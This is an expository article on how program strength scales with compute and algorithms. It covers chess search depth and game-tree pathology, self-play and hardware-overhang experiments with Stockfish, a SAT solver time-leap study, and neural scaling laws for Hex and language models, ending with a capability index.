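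Faster hardware could not have closed that gap. If those moves are plies, searching forty more would take 3²⁰ times the compute, or about 3.5 billion times, even with perfect pruning and only three moves in each position. Tinsley managed without that much compute, which Schaeffer attributed to experience. In a program, the closest equivalent to experience is a better evaluation function.

The evaluation function matters at every search depth, because the search only passes its scores back up the tree. Shannon pointed out that his function makes sense only in quiet positions. If the search stops just after White has taken a queen, the material count puts White nine points ahead, even if Black is about to take White's queen in return. He wanted the program to follow forcing lines until the captures were over before scoring the position. Later programs do this with a quiescence search, which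 continues past the main search's depth limit but considers only captures and sometimes checks.

Shannon also wanted the program to skip pointless moves, as people do. He cited an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master examined 44 positions before choosing a move. Shannon's simple machine would examine a billion positions to look three moves ahead for each side, and he still expected it to play weakly. By that comparison, knowing where to look and how to judge the resulting positions made up for a more than twenty-millionfold difference in the number of positions searched.

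Programmers found it hard to give a machine that kind of selectivity. Abramson recounts an early four-game match between a selective program, by Alan Kotok and McCarthy, and ITEP, which searched every move to a fixed depth. ITEP drew two games when it searched 3 plies and won two when it searched 5. Four games are weak evidence, and Abramson thinks the selective program discarded good moves along with the bad ones, which doesn't prove that selection is a poor idea. Searching the two extra plies takes 1,225 times as much work with plain minimax, and 35 times as much with perfect pruning.

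A better evaluation function usually takes longer to run, so it competes with depth for the same compute. With perfect pruning, a function that takes six times as long makes the search about one ply shallower, so it strengthens the program only if the better judgement is worth more than that ply. Under plain minimax, the function could take 35 times as long for the same loss of depth. Alpha-beta therefore increased the depth lost to slow, careful evaluation, and for many years the most successful chess programs searched as deeply as possible with fast, crude evaluation functions.

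### Perfect play

The horizon disappears when the search reaches the end of the game in every line. Each leaf is then a win, a draw or a loss, so minimax plays perfectly without needing estimates from the evaluation function, and more compute adds no strength. Any computer can search noughts and crosses this deeply, because there are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill nine squares.

In principle the same holds for chess. Given unlimited compute, a plain minimax program of a dozen lines would never lose a drawn position or fail to win a won one, even if its evaluation function scored every unfinished position as zero. Shannon described a game between two such players. They would study the starting position, and then one would resign or they would agree to a draw.

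Shannon also estimated how long it would take to search every possible game. Forty moves by each side, with a thousand combinations per pair of moves, make 10¹²⁰ games. He wrote that a machine checking one game per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. This was cautious, since the division gives about 10¹⁰⁶ years. Hsu (2025) estimates in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* that a large modern machine is about 10⁸ times faster than the one Shannon imagined, which still leaves around 10⁹⁸ years.

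Better algorithms reduce the problem far more than faster hardware does. Perfect alpha-beta pruning, an idea from the 1950s, would reduce 10¹²⁰ to about 10⁶⁰, a saving of sixty orders of magnitude, compared with eight from seventy-five years of hardware progress. The tree also repeats positions that can be reached by different orders of moves, and Shannon put the number of distinct positions at roughly 10⁴³. A machine that stored the result for each one could avoid most of the repetition, if a memory with that many entries could be built. Filling it at Hsu's speed would take more than 10²¹ years, over a hundred billion times the age of the universe.

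So compute alone can take minimax all the way to perfect chess in mathematics but not in any machine that people could build.

### When deeper search makes play worse

Until about 1980, nearly everyone who wrote game programs assumed that deeper search leads to better decisions. The evidence was good, but all of it came from experience with actual programs. When Dana Nau and Don Beal independently tried to prove the assumption with simple mathematical models, both got the opposite result.

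In Beal's model, the values minimax passes back up the tree were somewhat less trustworthy than the evaluation function's own scores, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved a stronger result for an infinite family of game trees. In these trees, every position in which the choice matters has $m$ good moves and $n$ bad ones, and the evaluation function makes random errors, independently at each position. For almost every pattern of errors, and all but a few values of $m$ and $n$, the chance of choosing a good move tends towards $m/(m+n)$ as the search gets deeper, which is the same as picking at random. This happens because all the moves become increasingly likely to receive the same value, so the program has to guess between them. Nau called this behaviour pathology.

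Search can make evaluation errors worse. *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) considers a player with two moves and an evaluation function that mistakes a win for a loss, or a loss for a win, with probability $e$. If $e$ is 10% and both moves win, a 1-ply search misjudges the player's position only when both scores are wrong, which happens 1% of the time. The error rate is 9% if one move wins and the other loses, but 19% if both lose, because a single mistaken score then makes the position look won. Taking the maximum of several uncertain scores favours the ones that are too high. Search therefore reduces the error in some parts of the tree and nearly doubles it in others, and in some trees the added errors accumulate.

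Nau then looked for pathology in a game with definite rules. Judea Pearl had invented a game in which the board is a grid of random ones and zeros. One player cuts it in half vertically and keeps one half, the other cuts what remains horizontally, and they go on until a single square is left. If it holds a one, whoever moved last wins. The obvious evaluation function counts the ones. In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (1982), Nau calculated how often a program would choose correctly with 15 plies to go, when one of its two moves wins and the other loses:

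| Search depth | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58.8% |
| 4 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 55.2% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 14 | 100% |

With 13 plies of search, the program did no better than chance. With 14, it played perfectly, because the search then reached far enough to determine the outcome exactly. Each position in this game has two moves, so the extra ply only doubled the number of leaves. A forecaster who had measured the program at every depth from 1 to 13 would have concluded that more compute was useless or slightly harmful.

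Inaccurate scoring late in the game can't explain why deeper search did worse. Counting the ones gives the right decision 94.7% of the time with three plies to go, compared with 58.8% with fifteen, so the deeper search was using much more accurate scores.

Chess programs do get better with depth, and most explanations of why chess differs from Pearl's game point to the structure of the game. The values of neighbouring positions are unrelated in Pearl's game, whereas one move in chess changes little, and a player who is a rook ahead usually stays a rook ahead after any sensible move. Nau tested this by changing how the board is filled while keeping the rules and the evaluation function the same. He gave each branch of the tree a value of +1 or −1 at random and put a one in a square if the branches leading to it added up to more than zero, so squares that shared many of these branches tended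 to match. In simulations with 14 plies to go, the share of correct decisions now rose with search depth, from 87.7% at 1 ply to 98.1% at 12.

Another explanation, from Pearl, is that real games can end early. According to Abramson, Pearl calculated that search helps in the simple model only if the evaluation function becomes at least 50% more accurate with every ply, which hardly ever happens in real games. But the program knows the exact value of an early ending, such as a checkmate twenty moves in, and if enough of these are within reach of the search, they supply the missing accuracy. Gerard Michon found that the pathology also disappears when the number of legal moves varies suitably from position to position. In Abramson's view, the original model was too uniform, and relaxing any one of several uniform features is enough to remove the pathology.

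Deeper search can still lead to worse decisions in real games. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) reports such situations in two chess endgames. Zuckerman and colleagues put the share at 5.5% to 9.2% of the chess positions tested, although deeper search still helped in those endgames overall. In Kalah, an African game of sowing seeds into pits, deeper search led to worse decisions throughout when each position had enough moves, though the experimenters had modified the rules somewhat to make the tests practical.

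Monte-Carlo tree search, which samples promising lines instead of examining every move, can have the same problem. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reports it in invented games and lists the conditions that make pathology most likely in minimax: many moves per position, neighbouring positions with unrelated values, and an evaluation function with only a few distinct scores.

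A program doesn't have to use all the compute available, so a programmer can have it stop searching where going deeper would make the error larger. Zuckerman and colleagues wrote a version of minimax that does this by passing an estimate of the error up the tree along with each value. In one setting for kalah, it beat ordinary minimax at every depth they tried.

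## What have experiments with game and search programs measured?

In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, tested how much search depth matters to a chess program by having copies of Belle, then the world computer chess champion, play each other. The copies used the same search procedure and evaluation function, but one looked further ahead, so the results measured only the effect of depth. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) describes these matches and the ones that followed.

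In Thompson's first experiment, from 1982, each version played 20 games against the version that searched one ply deeper, from 3 plies against 4 up to 7 against 8. An extra ply added 246 Elo points on average, enough for the deeper version to score about 80%, and the gain didn't shrink as depth increased. In the second experiment, from 1983, every version from 4 to 9 plies played every other, for 300 games in all. The average gain was 217 points per ply, with slight signs of shrinking from 6 plies onwards.

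With near-perfect alpha-beta pruning, searching one ply deeper takes about 5.9 times the compute, or 2.6 doublings. If Belle pruned that well, it gained roughly 85 to 96 rating points per doubling.

Heinz doubts that any of the early experiments could show whether the gains shrink with depth. The typical error falls only with the square root of the number of games. A 15–5 win in a 20-game match has a standard error of almost 10 percentage points. That score suggests a lead of 191 Elo points, but the 95% range runs from about 40 to 480. Other teams repeated Thompson's experiment with their own programs and got averages of about 195 to 232 points per ply, from matches of 16 to 80 games. For one program, The Turk, the gains seemed to grow with depth. Heinz calculated that each match would need at least 1,000 games to answer the question.

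Heinz then played that many, using the commercial program Fritz 6:

| Search depths (plies) | Deeper copy won | Drew | Lost | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
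| 12 against 11 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

The gain from an extra ply roughly halved between 7 plies and 12. The copy that searched deeper drew games it would have won at shallower depths, but it didn't lose more often. It probably won less because the weaker copy was also making fewer losing mistakes for the stronger one to exploit.

Extra search kept changing the programs' decisions, though. Heinz cites a test in which Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn had the program Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies. From 9 plies to 14, each extra ply changed its preferred move in about 15% to 17% of positions, and the rate hardly declined with depth. If Fritz behaved similarly, its move changes at greater depths must have improved its play less on average.

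These results relate strength to search depth, which is only an indirect measure of compute. At a nominal depth of 12 plies, Fritz searches some lines deeper and others less deeply, so an extra ply doesn't always multiply the compute by the same factor.

### One modern program on slower machines

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the LessWrong contributor Hippke varied compute directly. Stockfish 8, a chess program with a hand-written evaluation function, played about 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and a series of older programs. Hippke imitated slower machines by limiting how many positions Stockfish could search, then used old benchmark results to convert these limits into millions of instructions per second (MIPS). Hippke estimated the error at about 20%, and certainly less than 50%.

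Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 at 100,000 MIPS and 2,850 at 68 MIPS. The lower rating is roughly Garry Kasparov's level when he lost to Deep Blue in 1997. A 100 MHz 486 processor, which went on sale in 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS. By this estimate, an ordinary desktop computer could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did, if anyone had known how to write the program.

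The two ratings give the slope of the curve:

$$\frac{3400 - 2850}{\log_2(100{,}000/68)} = \frac{550}{10.5} \approx 52 \text{ Elo points per doubling}$$

or about 174 points for each tenfold increase. Hippke's post describes Elo as growing approximately "with the square of compute", but that can't be right. If it did, doubling the compute would quadruple the rating. Hippke's graph has a logarithmic scale for compute and an ordinary one for Elo, so a straight line on it means that each doubling adds the same number of points.

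The line isn't really straight either. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke halved Stockfish 8's compute twelve times and measured the loss at each step. The individual steps are noisy, so it helps to group them in fours:

| Positions searched per move | Rating | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 1903 to 2802 | 225 |
| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 2802 to 3205 | 101 |
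| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3205 to 3302 | 24 |

The figure of 52 points is therefore an average over part of a curve that steadily flattens. This flattening may also explain why rules of thumb have changed. According to *The New Chess World Champion*, written almost 18 years after Kasparov's defeat, people had once expected a doubling of speed to add 50 points but by then expected closer to 30.

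In a second post, Hippke also revised the dates by measuring how many positions Stockfish searched on old processors, instead of relying on MIPS. Hippke concluded that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a PC from 1997, whereas programs of the time didn't reach it on ordinary PCs until about 2006. Hippke thinks the new estimate is more accurate. By both estimates, the better algorithm was equivalent to at most around ten years of hardware progress, which the first estimate put at two to three orders of magnitude.

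It is still uncertain how flat the curve is at the top. *Useful data*, a collection of test results from the Stockfish developers, includes a 1,000-game match in which one copy had eight times as much thinking time as the other. The copy with more time won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5, a rating lead of 218 points, or 73 per doubling. If the copies searched a million positions per second and each game lasted 40 moves, they would have searched about 2 million and 17 million positions per move. Hippke's table shows a gain of only 62 points, or 21 per doubling, over nearly the same range.

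Some of this discrepancy may be chance, since Hippke's matches at the top of the range had only 100 games each. The starting positions probably matter too. Hippke used no opening book, while the developers started their games from a prepared set of openings. In another of the developers' tests, Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 164 points when games began from lopsided openings and by 72 when they began from a more balanced set, with the same thinking time in both cases.

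Measuring how much compute the weaker program needs to catch up avoids part of this problem. In shorter games between the same two versions, Stockfish 14 needed roughly five times as much thinking time with one set of openings and six times as much with the other. These multiples are much closer together than the Elo gaps.

### Better programs or bigger computers?

We can't tell why chess programs improved by measuring how Stockfish 8 responds to compute. Newer programs have better algorithms and run on faster machines, and their programmers designed them for those machines. An idea that helps only in a long search is useless on a slow computer, so it may look like pure software progress when it also required better hardware.

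In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed two matches to separate these causes. The matches would use a leading program and a typical machine from each of two periods.

In the first match, the old program runs on the old machine, and the new program gets less and less compute until the two are equally strong. This measures how much better the software has become at the job the old program was built for. In the second, the new program runs on the new machine, and the old program gets more and more compute until it catches up. This measures the general improvement in software together with its adaptation to bigger computers.

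In a hypothetical example from Christiano, the new program needs only 1% of the old machine's compute to match the old program, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new machine's compute to match the new one. The new software is then 100 times as efficient on the old task and 10,000 times as efficient on the new one, so adaptation accounts for another factor of 100. A single test on a machine between the two would give a number between 100 and 10,000, depending on the machine.

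The invented programs A and B, whose curves cross, are an extreme case. If B replaced A when the usual budget rose from 1 millisecond to 10 seconds, each would be a hundred times as efficient as the other at the budget usual in its time. B would be better suited to the larger budget, but not better in general.

Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a clean version of the experiment. He suggested the version of Fritz that won the 1995 computer championship as the old program and a recent Stockfish as the new one. He also wanted the tester to match the old machine's memory and to leave out opening books and endgame tables, because people had used large computers to produce some of them.

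### What the old Stockfish needed to catch up

Hippke had already tested a new chess program at old speeds, and then tried running an old program on new hardware. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes a first attempt with Rebel 6, from a family of programs that was among the strongest from 1980 to 2005. Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 of its games against Stockfish. This shows that the gap was large, but its size can't be estimated from a match in which one program never scores.

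A smaller gap was easier to measure, so Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the compute (range 30 to 35) to play equally well. Over those eight years, the speed of a good home processor running Stockfish rose about eightfold, from 10 million to 78 million positions per second. With eight times the compute, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points.

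The 189 points from faster hardware closed 30% to 50% of the gap between the two versions, depending on how one measures it. The gap was 631 points in the Stockfish developers' own tests, where versions play one another, and 379 in a rating list that includes many other programs. Hippke concludes that compute explains 30% to 50% of the progress in computer chess over this period, and algorithms the other 50% to 70%.

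That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the gap is between the two versions on equal hardware and so reflects only the gain from software. The gain from hardware is additional. The software gain was equivalent to five doublings of compute (32-fold), and the hardware gain was three doublings (8-fold). Software therefore accounts for five-eighths of the total, or about 63%, which happens to fall within Hippke's range.

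The numbers are also not fully consistent. If three doublings added 189 points and all five added 631, the last two added 442 between them, far more per doubling than the first three, whereas every other measurement suggests that the gains should shrink. The 379-point gap fits better, but it would still require the last two doublings to add 190 points between them, which is also more per doubling than the first three. The 32-fold figure comes from matching the two programs directly, so it doesn't have this problem and is probably the most useful number in the experiment.

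This figure is still for one family of programs in very fast games. Hippke's games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the Stockfish developers' results suggest that longer games would give a different ratio. When Stockfish 17 had 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long to match it. When Stockfish 17 had six times those limits, Stockfish 14 needed about sixteen times as long as Stockfish 17. The sixteen is an extrapolation, because the developers tested only up to eight times as long in the slower games, and Stockfish 17 was still ahead. Even so, the increase looks like the adaptation that Christiano wanted to measure.

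Stockfish 3 and 13 also differ in how they evaluate positions, since Stockfish has used a small neural network for this from version 12 onwards. The factor of 32 includes the effect of that change, and nobody can tell from this test how much of it would have come from refining the old approach.

Memory is a smaller concern. Hippke kept the table of examined positions at its usual size of 128 megabytes, which is more memory than most people's computers had in the early 1990s. Stockfish's developers found that version 15.1 lost about 48 points when the table was cut from 64 megabytes to one, and 95 points when it was cut from 256 megabytes to one in games four times as long. The loss depends on how full the table gets. A slow machine fills its table more slowly because it examines fewer positions, so a small table does less harm on the older computers that would have had one.

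### A neural chess program

Hippke also tested Leela Chess Zero, which uses a much larger neural network than Stockfish does. It reached about 3,000 points on a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish 8 reached the same level with about half the compute. Leela gained slightly more than Stockfish from additional compute and lost more on slow machines, especially without a graphics processor. Some of Leela's networks may be too large for an old machine to run.

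One likely reason is that a large network is a slow evaluation function, so a program with little compute can't search much. But a factor of two on one old processor is weak evidence that neural programs in general do badly with little compute. One commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that the neural Go program KataGo plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core while barely searching. Older Go programs couldn't reach that level even on large computing clusters.

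KataGo can do this because it has already been trained with a great deal of compute. If a tester counts only the compute used during the game, the trained network looks like a far better algorithm. The same commenter argued that this apparent improvement really comes from better hardware, since the basic ideas were old and became practical only when computers were fast enough to train large networks. Christiano's design excludes anything the old machine's owners couldn't have afforded to produce, so it would rule out KataGo's network in a match on old hardware.

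### Exponential compute for steady gains

Similar curves appear outside chess. Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso, in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of compute and performance in five fields:

| Field | Change with ten times the compute | Data points | Variation that compute explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 104 | 49% |
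| Temperature forecasts, 3 days ahead | error falls by 0.33°F | 22 | 94% |
| Protein structure prediction | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 5 | 87% |
| Oil exploration at BP | success rate rises by 43 percentage points | 33 | 85% |

In each field, performance rose by roughly the same amount each time compute grew by the same factor. In weather forecasting, this is partly because models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the length of each side produces eight times as many boxes to calculate.

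Some of these estimates are much better supported than others. Of about 200 papers on protein structure prediction, only five gave enough information about compute. The oil figure comes from one company because the data for three others were too few or too unreliable. If the same trend continued, two more tenfold increases in compute would add 86 percentage points to that company's success rate, which is impossible because it already succeeds half the time.

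A more serious problem is that each point on the chess graph is a different program. The records run from 1957 to 2019, and the later programs had better algorithms as well as faster computers. If both improved steadily, ratings would rise smoothly with compute whichever was responsible. The 242 points for a tenfold increase in compute therefore include some benefit from better algorithms. It makes sense that Stockfish 8, whose algorithm stayed the same, gained only about 174 points over the range that Hippke tested first, although a different range would have given a different number.

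For the same reason, the 12% of variation that compute leaves unexplained doesn't measure how much algorithms contributed. Thompson, Ge and Manso partly acknowledge this when they credit computing power together with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

They also argue that more compute causes better performance. For example, before the US weather agency asks for money to buy a faster computer, it gives its forecasts more computing time than usual to check whether they improve. This is good evidence that compute helps, but it doesn't show how much of the historical improvement would have happened with the algorithms of 1957.

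### Old and new solvers on old and new machines

Finding that out requires running old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did this for the satisfiability problem (SAT), in which a program must determine whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. SAT solvers try values and backtrack when they reach a contradiction. Since the late 1990s, most have also identified and recorded the cause of each contradiction to avoid repeating it.

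Fichte and colleagues set up a 467 MHz computer from 1999 and a server from 2019. Each solver got 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. These are the numbers they solved:

| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

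On average, the old solvers solved 80 problems on the new computer, and the new solvers solved 94 on the old one. Each group solved 124 problems in total, counting every problem that at least one of its solvers could solve. Fichte and colleagues conclude that progress in algorithms has been at least as important as in hardware.

The averages also allow a three-way split like the one Christiano proposed. Old solvers on the old computer solved about 53 problems, and new solvers on the new computer solved 191, an increase of 138. The new computer alone would have added 27 problems, and the new solvers alone 41. The remaining 70, about half of the increase, were solved only when the new solvers ran on the new computer.

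This makes it hard to say what percentage of the progress came from hardware. Upgrading the computer before the solvers adds 27 of the 138 problems, or 20%. Upgrading it after the solvers adds 97, or 70%. Both calculations are correct and use the same four averages.

Some solvers also changed rank between the old and new computers. Of the three old solvers, Grasp was the best on the 1999 computer and siege the worst. Grasp gained almost nothing from twenty years of hardware progress, and siege became the best of the three. MapleSat19 was the worst of the three modern solvers on the old computer, but the best of all the solvers on the new one. Fichte and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware.

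The choice of problems probably favours the new solvers, because the problems come from a set based on competitions in 2009 and 2012 that developers have often used to tune their programs. Fichte and colleagues chose the set because it was hard enough to be interesting but not out of reach for old solvers or old machines, and they warn that other problems or solvers might give different results. But the new solvers came close to solving all 200 problems on the new computer, so a harder set might have shown an even bigger gain.

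### Is chess too unusual to learn from?

Another commenter on Christiano's post objected that chess is a poor guide to AI because it is so easy to measure. Programmers have worked on chess for decades without a single breakthrough that solved it, so its long record reflects unusually slow progress. The commenter thought chess programs improved through "a slow accumulation of little tricks", such as more compact ways to store a position and better tables of openings. On other problems, one paper may cut the compute needed by twenty orders of magnitude, or programmers may find a good method early and rely on faster hardware afterward. Nobody knows in advance which of these patterns AI will follow.

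Christiano replied that machine learning is also a slow accumulation of little tricks. He knew of very few cases where a sudden breakthrough of that size solved a problem people already cared about, and he asked for examples. He agreed that board games attract early work because it is obvious how to start, but thought the same was true of SAT solving and factoring large numbers. In response to the worry about chess, he suggested studying many different problems instead of dismissing the one with the best data.

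The commenter is right that researchers can only run these experiments where people have kept old programs and agreed on a measure of success. Studies of SAT solving have the same bias, since the field has had regular competitions and a standard file format for decades. When a single insight solves a problem all at once, there is no series of programs to compare.

But alpha-beta pruning saves too much compute to be called a "little trick". Recording contradictions improved SAT solving so much that people in the field call it a revolution. Game playing and SAT solving both had major new ideas, and hardware still contributed a great deal.

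Go gives the objection more support. In Thompson, Ge and Manso's data, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with almost the same gain in Go as in chess, but compute explained only 49% of the variation in Go performance. Go programs typically fell about 400 Elo points above or below the trend line, compared with 180 for chess programs, so predictions of a Go program's strength from its compute alone could be badly wrong.

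## Do neural networks follow the same kind of curve?

Hippke could vary only the compute that Stockfish 8 used during a game, because the program was already finished. A neural network's performance depends on both training compute $T$ and inference compute $I$, so the curve $p(h)$ becomes a surface, $p(T, I)$.

Fixing one budget and varying the other gives an ordinary curve, a slice through the surface. The surface also has contour lines, like those on a hiking map, which join combinations of training and inference compute that give equal performance. A developer can use these lines to see how much of one budget can replace the other.

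### Two budgets in the game of Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, each trying to connect a different pair of opposite sides. The rules are the same at any board size, so researchers can make the game harder in small steps by enlarging the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained players on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using the method of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself.

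An AlphaZero-style player learns by playing against itself. Its network estimates who is winning in a position and which moves are promising. A tree search explores those moves, and the network then trains on the results, which makes the next search better.

On every board, strength stayed near the level of random play until training compute reached some minimum. It then climbed almost in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase, and went flat once play was perfect. Doubling the compute therefore added about 150 points, enough to score 70% against the player trained with half as much. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, a 2024 paper on the same family of programs, points out that this slope was the same on every board size. On larger boards, the climb only began and ended at higher levels of compute, so Jones could predict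 results on large boards from experiments on small ones, which needed less compute.

Jones also found that, along each contour line, ten times the training compute cut the inference compute needed by a factor of about fifteen, until the search had shrunk to a single position. Suppose a player has had 10¹⁵ FLOP of training and uses 10⁹ FLOP per move. With 10¹⁶ FLOP of training, it would need only about 6.7 × 10⁷ FLOP per move to play equally well. The extra training takes 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and saves about 9.3 × 10⁸ FLOP per move, so it reduces total compute after roughly 10 million moves. Someone who wants to play a single match would therefore do better to put extra compute into search, while a company serving millions of players would do better to put it into training.

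Strength also appears to follow a regular curve when only inference compute varies. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) used Jones's results for players that had searched 64 positions per move throughout training and then searched more or fewer in test games. Each position took about 4 million FLOP. A formula fitted to part of the curve accurately predicted the rest.

Developers don't always stop at the best point on the surface. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found similar scaling in the board games Connect Four and Pentago. For a fixed amount of training compute, the best choice was a large network whose training stopped long before its performance levelled off. If the same law holds for Go and chess, DeepMind could have got stronger programs from the same training compute by using networks up to a hundred times as large. But a larger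 network takes more compute to run on every move, which is a good reason to prefer a smaller one when playing time is limited.

### What falling prediction error says about ability

Jones was borrowing a method from research on language models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of many sizes to predict the next token in a text. They measured the loss, which is the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With the model size chosen well for each budget, the loss followed a power law in training compute $C$:

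$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

where $C_0$ is a constant. Ten times the compute reduces the loss by about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revised the advice on how to spend that compute. One of their fits gives the loss as

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

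where $N$ is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable internal numbers) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next, and the 1.69 is an estimate of that floor. Training takes about $6ND$ FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so a hundred times the compute calls for about ten times as many of each.

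DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. Its earlier model Gopher, trained with about the same compute, had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, a difference of less than 3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5% and Gopher 60%.

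A small fall in loss can evidently go with a large gain in ability, and there is a simple reason. Suppose a task needs 100 correct tokens in a row, and the model gets each one right with probability $q$, independently of the others:

| Chance of getting one token right | Loss on these tokens | Chance of getting all 100 right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.051 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 90% |

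These changes would barely affect the loss on ordinary text, because the tokens that decide whether a proof or a program works are a small share of all tokens. For the same reason, the loss can fall without any improvement at a particular task, if the model has mostly become better at predicting something else. The scaling law predicts only the average error, so researchers still have to test the model to find out what it can do.

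The law may also change along the curve. Genewein and colleagues describe scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range, and mention cases where simple ones fail. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* handles such cases with a formula that joins several power laws at smooth bends. The formula works well when the measurements include the bend, but measurements that stop before it may give little indication of where it is.

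### Putting many models on one capability scale

Measuring ability directly has its own problem. A test that separates this year's models is usually too hard for models from three years ago and will be too easy for next year's. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. Hardly any model had taken all of them, but there was enough overlap to link them. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

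$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

where $C$ is now the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the model should score 50%. As with Elo, the zero point is arbitrary, and so is the size of the unit. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

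No information about compute goes into these estimates. Afterwards, Ho and colleagues compared them with the training compute $F$ of models that shared a recipe, and fitted a straight line:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here $k$ is the return on compute, and $b$ is the quality of the algorithm and data. They estimated $k$ from three families of models released by Meta, each in four sizes.

For the original LLaMA family, $k$ was 0.18. With that value, $b$ rose by 0.30 a year among the most capable models. To see what this saves, hold $C$ constant. If $b$ goes up by 0.30, $k \ln F$ has to go down by 0.30, so $\ln F$ falls by 0.30/0.18, or 1.67. The compute needed to reach the same capability therefore shrinks by a factor of

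$$e^{0.30/0.18} = e^{1.67} \approx 5$$

every year. A developer who had kept the old recipe would have needed about five times the compute to get the same improvement.

This factor depends heavily on $k$, which is in the exponent. Llama 2 gave a $k$ of 0.20 and an annual saving of about 4-fold, while Llama 3.1 gave 0.12 and about 20-fold. Ho and colleagues found the 20-fold figure suspicious but had no strong reason to exclude it, and their overall range is 1 to 50. They also assumed that new algorithms don't change $k$, but didn't have enough data to test this.

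### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, the research group where several of these authors work, publishes a regularly updated version of the scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's table of scores from September 2026 includes the four original LLaMA models, and the $6ND$ rule gives their training compute:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
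|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 4.0 × 10²² | 96 |
| LLaMA-13B | 7.8 × 10²² | 100 |
| LLaMA-33B | 2.7 × 10²³ | 107 |
| LLaMA-65B | 5.5 × 10²³ | 110 |

Between the smallest and largest models, the slope is about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The margins of error are wide (86 to 103 for the smallest model), so the true slope could be quite different. Ho and colleagues' $k$ of 0.18 gives a slope of about 10 points.

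The same rise in capability can look gradual on one benchmark and sudden on another. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which are equally difficult but have different slopes. Going from a score of 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points, that improvement would take nearly a thousand times the compute on WeirdML and about twelve times on ARC-AGI.

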